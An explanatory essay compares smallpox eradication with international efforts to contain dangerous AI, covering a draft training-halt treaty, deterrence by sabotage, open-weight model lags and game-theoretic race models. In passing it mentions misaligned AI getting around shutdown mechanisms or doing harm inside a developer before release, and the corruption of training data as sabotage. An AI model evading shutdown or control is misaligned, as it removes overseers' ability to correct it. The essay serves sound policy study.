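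*Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history, describes how Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy minister of health, revived the idea of eradicating smallpox at the 1958 World Health Assembly. Because the Assembly was meeting in Minneapolis, Zhdanov opened with a letter from an American president, Thomas Jefferson, to Edward Jenner, the pioneer of vaccination, predicting that people would one day know smallpox only from old traditions. The Soviet Union offered the WHO 25 million doses of vaccine. It also stood to benefit from eradication. It had stopped the disease from spreading at home in 1936, but infected travelers from Afghanistan and Iran kept starting new outbreaks, and it recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957.

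The World Health Assembly voted unanimously for eradication in 1959, but the vote committed nobody to very much. The WHO put the cost of vaccinating everyone in the infected countries at $97.7 million, while its smallpox budget for 1960 was about $191,000, and no delegate mentioned the gap. The Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox* explains that the plan left most of the cost and staffing to national governments. Many of them did little. Some countries had mainly variola minor, a mild form that killed few people, and several large countries, including China, did not belong to the WHO. Nobody knew how many cases there were, because countries reported as few as one in 100, according to the Center for Global Development.

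In 1966 the World Health Assembly agreed, by a very narrow margin, to set aside $2.4 million for the first year of the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, which began on 1 January 1967. At the time 31 countries and territories still had smallpox, with 10 to 15 million cases a year. The WHO's smallpox staff grew from about half a dozen to 50 in 1967 and later to more than 100.

Americans and Soviets worked together throughout. D. A. Henderson, an American, led the program from Geneva, and many epidemiologists Zhdanov had trained joined it as staff or consultants. Henderson and the Soviet physician Ivan Ladnyi later wrote the official history with three colleagues (Fenner, Henderson and colleagues, in *Smallpox and its Eradication*). The United States became the largest donor, and its health officials designed a combined smallpox and measles vaccination campaign for about 20 countries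 in West Africa.

The cooperation required little trust between the two governments. Each could send vaccine or people without revealing secrets, and neither gained an advantage over the other when smallpox disappeared from a third country. The WHO had accepted the Soviet vaccine on condition that its quality was acceptable, and after 1967 its staff applied the same condition to all vaccine used in the programs it supported, so recipients did not have to rely on donors' assurances about quality.

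In western and central Africa, 17 of 21 countries were free of smallpox within two years. Brazil followed in 1971. Bangladesh had just got rid of the virus when refugees returning after its war of independence brought it back. In September 1973, five countries still had smallpox: Bangladesh, India, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. Tens of thousands of health workers in the four Asian countries searched for cases and contained each outbreak they found, stopping the virus there by the end of 1975.

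Ethiopia came last, much as Varian's model would suggest. It had the milder form of smallpox, so it had less to gain from eradication. Civil strife and a lack of roads also made the work unusually hard. Teams using helicopters and local volunteers contained its last outbreak in August 1976, but refugees from a civil war took the virus into Somalia. The last natural case occurred there on 26 October 1977.

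### What it cost and who paid

*Lessons and Benefits*, another chapter of the official history, puts the cost of the program from 1967 to 1979 at about $23 million a year. Foreign donors and international organizations paid $98 million of the total, about twice what the WHO had expected. The infected countries paid about $200 million.

Smallpox cost the world more than $1,350 million in 1967 alone, by the same chapter's estimate. About $1,000 million of that is a rough figure for the lost economic output of people who died, extrapolated from a study of India. The figures for the United States are firmer. In 1968 the country spent about $150 million protecting itself from a disease that was no longer present there, including vaccinations, quarantine and time off work for people who reacted badly to the vaccine. Nine people died from the vaccine that year. If the United States had paid for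 the whole global program, it would have recovered the money in two years by no longer having to spend on protection. It actually paid much less, and by one estimate it saves the total of its contributions every 26 days.

*The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* lists several planned sources of outside support, including the WHO's own budget, a voluntary fund that took cash or goods and let donors choose which country to help, and direct aid from governments. In the poorest countries, the work often depended on small amounts of ready cash. Health workers there could not travel because their governments paid allowances late or ran out of money for gasoline, so the WHO covered these costs. It also funded rewards for people who reported cases. In India the program made small payments to infected families who lived by begging, so that they could afford to stay in isolation.

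Raising this money was harder than it should have been. *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett 2007) puts the benefits of eradication at more than 400 times the cost, and argues that in theory neither the infected countries nor the donors had reason to free-ride. *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarizes Barrett's work, nevertheless partly blames free-riding among donors. That is plausible, because donations add up regardless of who gives them, even when the goal is a weakest-link good, which requires every country to succeed. A dollar from Sweden buys as much vaccine as a dollar from the United States, so each donor can hope that another will pay.

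The official history attributes the lack of money more to politics than to free-riding. Ministers get gratitude from patients who are treated, but not from people who never caught the disease. Governments and donors also planned three to five years ahead, and in most countries it was hard to hold their interest much longer. The two explanations could both be right, and either way the program nearly failed for lack of sums that were trivial to the countries concerned.

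### Why it worked

A government that eliminated smallpox at home saved its own citizens whatever its neighbors did, whereas a high number in the minimum-effort experiment was wasted if anyone else chose a low one. Only the final gain, the freedom to stop vaccinating, depended on every country. A health minister who doubted that the world would ever eradicate the disease still had good reason to fight it at home. Each country that succeeded also made eradication more believable to the next, much as the groups in the experiment that grew slowly kept choosing high numbers.

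Smallpox itself was suited to eradication because it had no animal host and people without symptoms did not spread it. Survivors were immune for life, and the vaccine tolerated heat well. The rash was so distinctive that ordinary villagers could recognize it from a picture on a card.

Some governments concealed smallpox cases, and no country would stop vaccinating just because a neighbor said it was free of the disease. From 1973 the WHO sent independent commissions of scientists, deliberately including skeptics, to places where smallpox had been common. They went at least two years after the last known case. Indonesia told its commission in 1974 that it could go anywhere, see any record and question anyone, and most other countries then gave the same access. In all, 22 commissions visited 63 countries. A global commission declared smallpox eradicated in December 1979, and the World Health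 Assembly endorsed its finding in May 1980.

Outsiders could also do much of the work themselves. On Anarchia, the other owners could build up the low stretch of dike if its owner could not afford to. Paying for help is usually easier than persuading the weakest member to act, but outsiders still need permission to enter. When lower officials stalled, WHO staff sometimes appealed directly to heads of state. They generally got permission in the end, partly because no government wanted to keep smallpox, whereas many governments want to keep building AI.

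Donors also gave up little. Smallpox vaccine cost a cent or two a dose, and governments could give it away without making their own citizens wait, which was not true of COVID-19 vaccine for the governments that outbid COVAX.

### The stocks that remain

In 1978, as MoneyWeek's *9 December 1979* recounts, one more person caught smallpox and died, in Birmingham, England. The virus had apparently escaped from a laboratory at the city's medical school. Other laboratories destroyed their samples or handed them over, until only two officially held the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union, now Russia.

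The World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off a decision to destroy these last stocks. Both governments say they need them for research on vaccines and drugs. Destroying the stocks would be a case of mutual restraint in Barrett's scheme, but it would be harder to verify than eradication was, because doctors could search a district for people with a rash and nobody can search every freezer in a rival country for a vial. Even if both governments wanted the virus gone, each would have to wonder whether the other had kept some.

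## Proposals to contain dangerous AI in every country

Containing dangerous AI means making sure that nobody anywhere builds, releases or keeps running such a system. Far more organizations could one day hold a dangerous AI than the two laboratories that officially hold the smallpox virus. Any of them might lose control of it, publish it or let a thief copy it, and one failure could harm everyone, so containment looks like a weakest-link good.

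### How the risk grows with each holder

Suppose each holder has a 99 percent chance of keeping its system contained for a year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* holders all succeed for *t* years is then 0.99<sup>*nt*</sup>.

| Holders | Chance of no failure in one year | Chance of no failure in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 61% |
| 10 | 90% | 37% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.7% |

With ten holders, a failure becomes more likely than not within seven years.

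Real failures might not be independent, since frontier developers use similar training methods and chips and hire from the same small pool of researchers. If a shared flaw made all the holders fail together or not at all, the chance of a year without failure would be 99 percent however many there were. But if they did fail, no developer would have a trustworthy AI left to help with the defense.

Some holders would also be less careful than others. Suppose nine out of ten holders each have a 99.9 percent chance of success each year and the tenth has a 90 percent chance. The chance that all ten succeed in a given year is about 89 percent. Making the nine careful holders perfect would raise it only to 90 percent, while improving the tenth to 99.9 percent would raise it to about 99 percent.

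The table also assumes that nobody can respond to a failure. If the rest of the world could stop nine escapes in ten, ten holders would get through ten years without disaster 90 percent of the time instead of 37 percent, the same improvement as making every holder ten times more reliable. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) doubt that the world can count on such a defense. They expect AI to help create some weapons, perhaps biological ones, that are cheap to use and extremely hard to stop. Defenders may eventually be able to secure all critical computer systems, but attackers could get capable AI first.

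Most countries hold no dangerous AI and can do their part by not building any. In Barrett's classification, which AI Impacts applied to AI in 2016, securing nuclear materials is a weakest-link good, while preventing the spread of nuclear weapons is a matter of mutual restraint. Containing AI would take both, because the few holders of dangerous AI would have to guard it and everyone else would have to refrain from building it. A country that could not build such AI anyway gives up little by refraining, but it gives up more as the technology gets cheaper.

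### Which parts of AI safety one country can supply

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, a 2025 report by Blomquist, Siegel and other researchers from Oxford, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Concordia AI and other institutions, finds that AI safety includes all three kinds of public good. A breakthrough in formal verification, which proves mathematically that software behaves as intended, would be a best-shot good. Common standards for assessing AI need contributions from many countries, or developers may move to wherever the rules are loosest. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link good, because every country where someone develops or deploys AI needs it.

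Even if one laboratory discovered how to control advanced AI, the world could still suffer because another developer didn't use the method. Doctors had every reason to adopt dexamethasone for COVID-19, but a developer in a race has less reason to adopt a safety method that delays its next model, since it bears the delay itself while most of the protection goes to others. Blomquist and colleagues therefore expect companies and countries to free-ride on one another's safety work. A great power might gain enough from safety to fund it alone, but it could also intensify the race if it wrote the standards to suit itself.

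Sharing safety work can also spread dangerous capabilities, a problem Blomquist and colleagues call the "safety-capability paradox". Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, can help people oversee an AI or build a more powerful one. The same is true of research on making AI reliable, giving it the right aims, and supervising systems that outperform their supervisors. A government that shared such work might therefore help a rival build more powerful AI. Blomquist and colleagues suggest passing some of the work through trusted intermediaries, or disclosing the principles without the sensitive details.

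Sharing other safety work, such as testing protocols, shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response plans, reveals much less. Most of these are basic measures that every country with AI would need, so leading states could help the countries with the weakest safeguards without revealing their own most valuable research. These measures would help less against a misaligned AI able to get around a shutdown mechanism. Protection against such an AI depends on the research that states have most reason to keep secret.

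Poorer countries have their own reasons to be wary of safety rules, which could slow their access to AI's benefits even though they build little frontier AI. Blomquist and colleagues compare this with the climate negotiations, which settled on "common but differentiated responsibilities" after developing countries objected that limits on emissions would hold back their industries. The researchers also warn that calling AI safety everyone's responsibility could let the few developers that create most of the danger avoid responsibility for it.

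### How the number of holders could grow

Few organizations can train a frontier model today because few can get enough chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors inside them, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes a machine needed to produce those processors. China is building its own supply chain, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could monitor the production of AI chips fairly easily.

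Better training methods weaken this bottleneck. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that now takes 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations to train would take 10<sup>22</sup>. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, can perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations in a week. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

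Someone who steals a copy of a model's parameters doesn't need chips to train it. Security at AI companies may not be much of an obstacle. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a single undisclosed flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging program, would be enough to spy on most of these companies. A rival can also acquire some of a model's abilities by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's answers.

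Anyone who downloads an open-weight model's parameters has its capabilities. The number of holders of a given capability therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind the closed models that companies keep on their own servers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag in days. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

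Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and in October its *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking ability at six to seven months. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, measured a lag of four to seven months for a model released in June, compared with six to ten months for models from the first nine months of 2025. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on the questions in a public test, so the longer figure may be more accurate.

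All these lags are short compared with the time it takes to negotiate a treaty. If a closed model turned out in January to be capable of something catastrophic, anyone might have a model with the same ability by autumn, perhaps by April. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that a shrinking lag gives defenders less time to prepare. The Decoder adds that users can easily bypass the safeguards on an open-weight model. Developers may get more warning from their own unreleased models.

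### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In the summer of 2026 Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same Chinese series, came close to the frontier, and American companies argued over whether to restrict open-weight models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) describes a letter of 24 July that 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and later OpenAI. The signatories argued that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, and that outsiders can find and fix flaws in a model they can examine. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that four days later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, presented wide access to superintelligence as protection against control by a handful of companies and governments.

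Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, replied to the letter on 27 July. He feared that authoritarian governments would build the strongest models and that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He asked for mandatory safety tests, tighter controls on chips and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, but not for a ban on open weights. Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), which favors open models.

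The letter is right that openness helps people discover flaws, since only one of many researchers has to succeed. But openness also makes flaws harder to fix. The developer of a closed model can correct it for every user at once or switch it off, whereas a correction to an open-weight model reaches only those who choose to install it, and the flawed copies remain. Zuckerberg's argument is a version of the view that many AI owners keep one another in check. It is more convincing if defenders with AI can stop attackers with AI than if one careless user can do irreversible harm. An American ban would not have recalled Kimi K3, which came from China.

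### A treaty to halt training everywhere

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. Their draft agreement of November 2025 would halt progress toward it, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely. They would prefer to limit models' abilities, but nobody can reliably predict those before training, so the draft limits the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The last column of the table assumes that 16 H100 chips run at half their top speed, which gives about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second.

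| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No approval needed | Up to 7.3 days |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | US and Chinese inspectors must approve the run first | 7.3 days to 2 years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited, with a few exceptions | More than 2 years |

The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. People could keep using existing models but could not retrain them with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

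Within 120 days, governments would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility and register it. Owners could keep their chips and run existing models on them. Inspectors, aided by cameras and power meters, would check that nobody was training a new model. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so connecting the chips with slow cables could prevent training while still allowing existing models to run. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center.

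Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data center with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about 1,000, and expect the agencies would have difficulty below 100. On the table's assumptions, 100 hidden H100s would reach the prohibited level in about four months, and 1,000 would reach it in 12 days. A model at that level would probably be far from superintelligence with today's methods. But if methods kept improving, the limit would have to fall by a factor of three each year to prevent the same abilities.

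The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with work on more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea, but argue that if only computing were limited, AI could still advance through better methods. The draft allows research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. The ban would be hardest to enforce against a few people working on an entirely new approach with ordinary computers.

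In principle, every country has to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. By Raschka's measure, the gap had shrunk to about three months by December 2026. If both countries stopped, the next competitor might need a couple of years. Under the draft, these two countries would join first and use their influence to bring in the rest.

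Countries that stayed out of the agreement would still benefit if nobody built a superintelligence, which gives them a reason to free-ride. To encourage them to join, the draft would let only members buy and run AI chips. A country without chips could do little harm at first, though it could do more each year if training methods leaked or improved. If a non-member tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, then sabotage its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centers. They would act without that country's permission, whereas the WHO's smallpox teams waited for permission to enter. A member could leave on 12 months' notice but would have to surrender or disable its large clusters first.

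The plan would concentrate a great deal of power in the United States and China. They would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement and could decide whether anyone else joined. The council could amend the text without other countries' consent. Every decision would need both countries' agreement, including a decision to inspect a suspected secret site, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. The other would then have to rely on whistleblowers, its own spies and the inspectors already at declared facilities. If it was still suspicious, the draft would allow it to use force, though doing so against a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous.

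Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers. But they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave between one and ten people in charge of the most powerful technology in history. This is a good reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less persuasive to people who expect slower progress, because they would see the surveillance and lost benefits as certain and the danger as distant.

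Scher and colleagues also accept that governments do not yet want such an agreement, so they propose to build up to it in stages, beginning with transparency. With each year of delay, there would be more chips to find and cheaper ways to train models. If someone had already trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to police how people used it as well as what they trained, which would be more intrusive.

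### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary halt would fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. They propose deterrence through a strategy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state tried to dominate the world with superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the state to keep control of the AI or lose it. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

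Rivals would begin with espionage. They could then covertly corrupt a model's training data or parameters, much as the Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If that failed, they could openly attack a data center's cooling or power supply, then bomb the center itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Protecting a project against all of this would be very hard. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and its owners would still have to guard against hackers and disloyal staff.

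The threat of sabotage can work without any state signing an agreement. Sabotage is a best-shot good because a single capable rival can stop a dangerous project, whereas containment by treaty can fail if one holder of dangerous AI breaks the rules. Sabotage also works when the state racing to build AI does not believe in the danger, while a treaty requires persuading that state first.

When any state can disable an AI project on its own, the most suspicious one can decide for everyone. If five states could each do so, and each had an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless project for a threat, the chance of at least one needless attack would be about 23 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs often go wrong unpredictably, which makes sabotage easier to hide. But it also means a state may miss an attack and learn nothing from it, or blame a rival for an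 ordinary fault and retaliate.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to reduce these dangers by agreeing in advance which actions count as escalation, placing large data centers far from cities and allowing inspections. AI systems might carry out some of the inspections and report only whether a project broke the rules, without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and they hope the threat of sabotage will push states toward better verification. The two proposals could end up similar in practice, since Scher and colleagues would use sabotage to enforce their treaty and Hendrycks and colleagues would use inspections to make the standoff more stable.

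Only states that can monitor and disrupt a rival's AI projects have any influence in this scheme. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that the scheme is stable only if each side can do both. If only one side could, it might stop its rivals' projects and continue its own. Most countries could do neither and would have even less say than under the treaty.

A holdout's best chance would be to stay small or hidden, because threats work best against states with large data centers to lose. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore add a separate program to keep chips and stolen models away from terrorists and what they call rogue states. That program would have to work almost everywhere, since one country with weak controls could undermine it. Sabotage also has to happen before a developer publishes a model's parameters, because destroying the data center that trained the model does nothing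 to the copies.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as promising because it slows both sides, whereas an ordinary race speeds both up, but warns that deterrence could lead to war. The danger could grow as AI improves. If better surveillance and computer security made covert sabotage impossible, a state that wanted to stop its rival could threaten it only with missiles.

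## Models and experiments on the race to build AI

A treaty or the threat of sabotage would be unnecessary if developers had strong enough reasons of their own to slow down. Economists and philosophers have built formal models of when developers would have such reasons, and experimenters have had people, and later language models, play simplified versions of the race.

### Cutting safety to win

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

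A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 after any disaster. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward its rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the runner-up. If the leader's safety is *s*, the runner-up can still win by setting its own safety just below *s* − 0.3, for a payoff of about *s* − 0.3. If it lets the leader win, its payoff is (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. The leader therefore cuts its safety until the runner-up has nothing to gain by going lower, which happens at *s* = 0.3/*e*. With an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With an enmity of 0.5, it is 40 percent.

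The table below shows the chance of disaster, calculated with the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues, when *μ* is 2. At that value, the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
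| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Having more teams in the race usually makes it more dangerous. A team that cuts safety bears the extra risk only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when there are more of them. If capabilities are public, having more teams also tends to narrow the gap between the top two. Information about capabilities adds to the danger because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to risk cutting safety.

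But extra teams can make the race safer if capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to take risks. With *μ* at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by merging teams and building trust between them. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add another way, in which developers promise to give good causes a share of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose they promise half, and consider money that goes to those causes 40 percent as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then has the same effect as an enmity of 0.625, and a leader with an advantage of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. The promise would take effect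 only if every competitor signed, and a company that won the race might be powerful enough to ignore the courts and break its promise.

### When firms would slow down on their own

The teams in this model choose their safety once and cannot respond to one another, but real developers can watch their rivals and change speed. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two profit-seeking firms would pace AI without a government forcing them to. Pacing means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. Several heads of AI companies called for it in September 2026.

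At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (its maximum). Its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which includes both research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed rate *g* that is slower than top speed. There is no risk while the more advanced firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the yearly hazard may grow with how far capability exceeds safety.

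Each firm's profit grows at a rate of *α* times its own speed and shrinks at a rate of *β* times its rival's. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms' profits grow when they advance together. Each firm discounts future profit at a rate *r*.

Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behavior, or profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always go at top speed. In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race some way past the safety level before pausing to let safety or its rival catch up. Firms that are level race until they reach the safety level and then advance alongside it at speed *g*. If they have already passed it, they pause, unless safety is so far behind that waiting would not be worthwhile. A profile is an equilibrium if neither firm could do better by changing only its own behavior at any point in the race.

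Suppose that *α* is 0.30, *β* is 0.20, *r* is 0.15 and *g* is 0.5, with a constant yearly hazard *λ* beyond the safety level. Two firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, their profits grow by 5 percent a year, and the value of all their future profits, measured in years of current profit, is:

1/(*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

If both race, profits grow by 10 percent a year until disaster strikes, and the value is:

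1/(*r* − *α* + *β* + *λ*) = 1/(0.05 + *λ*)

The two are equal at a hazard of 5 percent a year.

| Yearly hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Which profiles are equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 14.3 | 10 | 18% | Racing only |
| 5% | 10 | 10 | 39% | Racing and pacing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | 63% | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | 86% | Pacing only |

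The 5 percent figure is the lower of two cutoffs, given by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If both firms pace for a year instead of racing, each earns about 5 percent less profit from then on but avoids a year of risk. A leader that slows down alone gives up about 15 percent, because it loses its own growth and its rival doesn't slow down in return. The upper cutoff, (1 − *g*)*α*, is therefore 15 percent. Above it, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never will.

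Between the cutoffs, the firms face something close to a trust dilemma. At a hazard of 10 percent, both would rather pace, but a firm does best to race if it expects its rival to race whatever happens. Below 5 percent, trust would not help, because each firm earns more when both race than when both pace.

At a hazard of 2 percent, the firms race toward an 18 percent chance of disaster within ten years, and neither would prefer joint pacing, because they count only their own lost profits and ignore the harm to everyone else. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a similar gap when firms profit from AI agents that nobody has checked while society bears the risk. If each firm also cared about the harm to others as much as it would about losing 37 years of its current profit, it would prefer joint pacing even at 2 percent. A public that valued its own survival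 would want pacing at hazards far below those at which the firms would choose it.

When safety work is faster, firms that keep to the safety level give up less growth, so raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the cutoffs to 2 and 6 percent. Patient firms also have more reason to pace themselves when the hazard rises during the race, because they give more weight to the dangerous later years.

Firms that wait too long to slow down may never do so. At a hazard of 10 percent, two evenly matched firms that have already passed the safety level will pause only if safety can catch up within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they keep racing, because their existing models would stay dangerous during a pause and they would also lose years of growth.

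### What rivals can see

Pacing works in this model because each firm sees immediately when the other speeds up. Real developers have internal models that outsiders know little about, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider the case where each firm's progress stays hidden for a fixed time before deployment. In their worked example, a firm that secretly races builds a lead equal to half a year of top-speed progress for every year it goes unnoticed, and it keeps that lead even if its rival starts racing as soon as it finds out.

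At a hazard of 10 percent, pacing can last only if progress stays hidden for less than about 5.75 years, a generous limit when firms release models every few months. At 6 percent, the limit is about one year. Pacing is therefore most fragile when the danger is barely great enough to justify it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could let outside evaluators, such as the research organization METR, follow their internal work. In their model, a hidden system poses no danger until its developer deploys it, but a misaligned AI might do harm inside the company before then, which would be another reason to let evaluators in early.

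Openness looks dangerous in the model by Armstrong and colleagues because each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it can use news that a rival is close only to cut safety. Firms here can change speed at any time, so openness looks helpful because they can use the same news to reward restraint or respond to a breach.

Better information does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that suspect their rival may be the kind of firm that never stops. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting more quickly that a rival has stopped can at first make matters worse, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped than stop first. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

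### When a moratorium would serve a state's interests

States care about power and survival as well as profit. Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The outcome depends on four variables:

- The capability gap, *Δ*, is how far one state is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0, where the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
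- The cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*, is measured against the value of winning safely, which is 1.
- Technological uncertainty, *σ*, is how unpredictable the race is, given that nobody knows what building superintelligence would take.

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, while a state that pauses has none. They draw the 15 percent from surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 percent saw at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome. These answers are good reason to take the danger seriously, but they could support quite different figures.

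Consider two evenly matched states with *W* at 1 and *σ* at 0.1. If one pauses, the other can raise its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent by racing. Roussel and colleagues' formulas then give three possible situations, or "worlds", depending on *C*:

- If *C* is below about 1.6, both states race. They call this Preemption.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. This is the Trust world.
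- If *C* is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does. This is Safe Harmony.

The fourth world, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The leader pauses, because it will probably win anyway and wants to avoid a catastrophe. The other state races to raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so a moratorium would fail even though the stronger state wanted it.

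The next table shows how the thresholds for evenly matched states move when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Mutual pausing is stable if *C* is above | Mutual racing is stable if *C* is below |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (*W* = 0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Less predictable race (*σ* = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 percent risk from racing instead of 15 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

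When *W* is 1, a state with a *C* of 0 considers losing control no worse than losing the race, while a state with a *C* of 1.6 considers losing control worse by 1.6 times the value of winning. Two evenly matched governments that fear defeat about as much as extinction will therefore both race in the original case. Mutual pausing would become stable if the race were much less predictable, with *σ* above about 0.42. With *σ* still at 0.1, a government with the same fears would pause whatever its rival did if its lead gave it more than about a 95 percent chance of winning when both made the same choice.

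Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of *C* are rising. They cite open letters from scientists, polls, the international AI safety summit of 2023 and the safety institutes that several states have founded since. But a state can found a safety institute and still race, so this is better evidence of concern than of what governments would give up. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that there seems to be little room for a moratorium at present. Two of the seven work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a ban on superintelligence.

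In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman place the actual race in what would be the Trust world. They argue that a system powerful enough to give a decisive military advantage could also overwhelm its owner. A high *W* would then bring a high *C*, whereas Roussel and colleagues treat the two variables as independent. Losing control would also be more likely, because an advantage that large probably requires very fast progress, which would leave little time to develop new methods of control.

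They add that winning might be worth less than it seems, because whoever controlled such a system could overthrow their own government, and a rival that saw defeat coming might attack first. These points are persuasive to someone who expects a decisive advantage, since they follow from the same premise. They are less persuasive to a government that is racing for ordinary economic or military gains.

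Roussel and colleagues make pausing look somewhat better than it would be, because in their model a state that pauses can still win the race, and its superintelligence is then perfectly safe. They also treat each state as one decision-maker, although they point out that a president who faces an election every four years may choose differently from a state that plans for decades. Their model ends the race as soon as someone wins, but as they also note, a state that loses might go on to build a dangerous system of its own.

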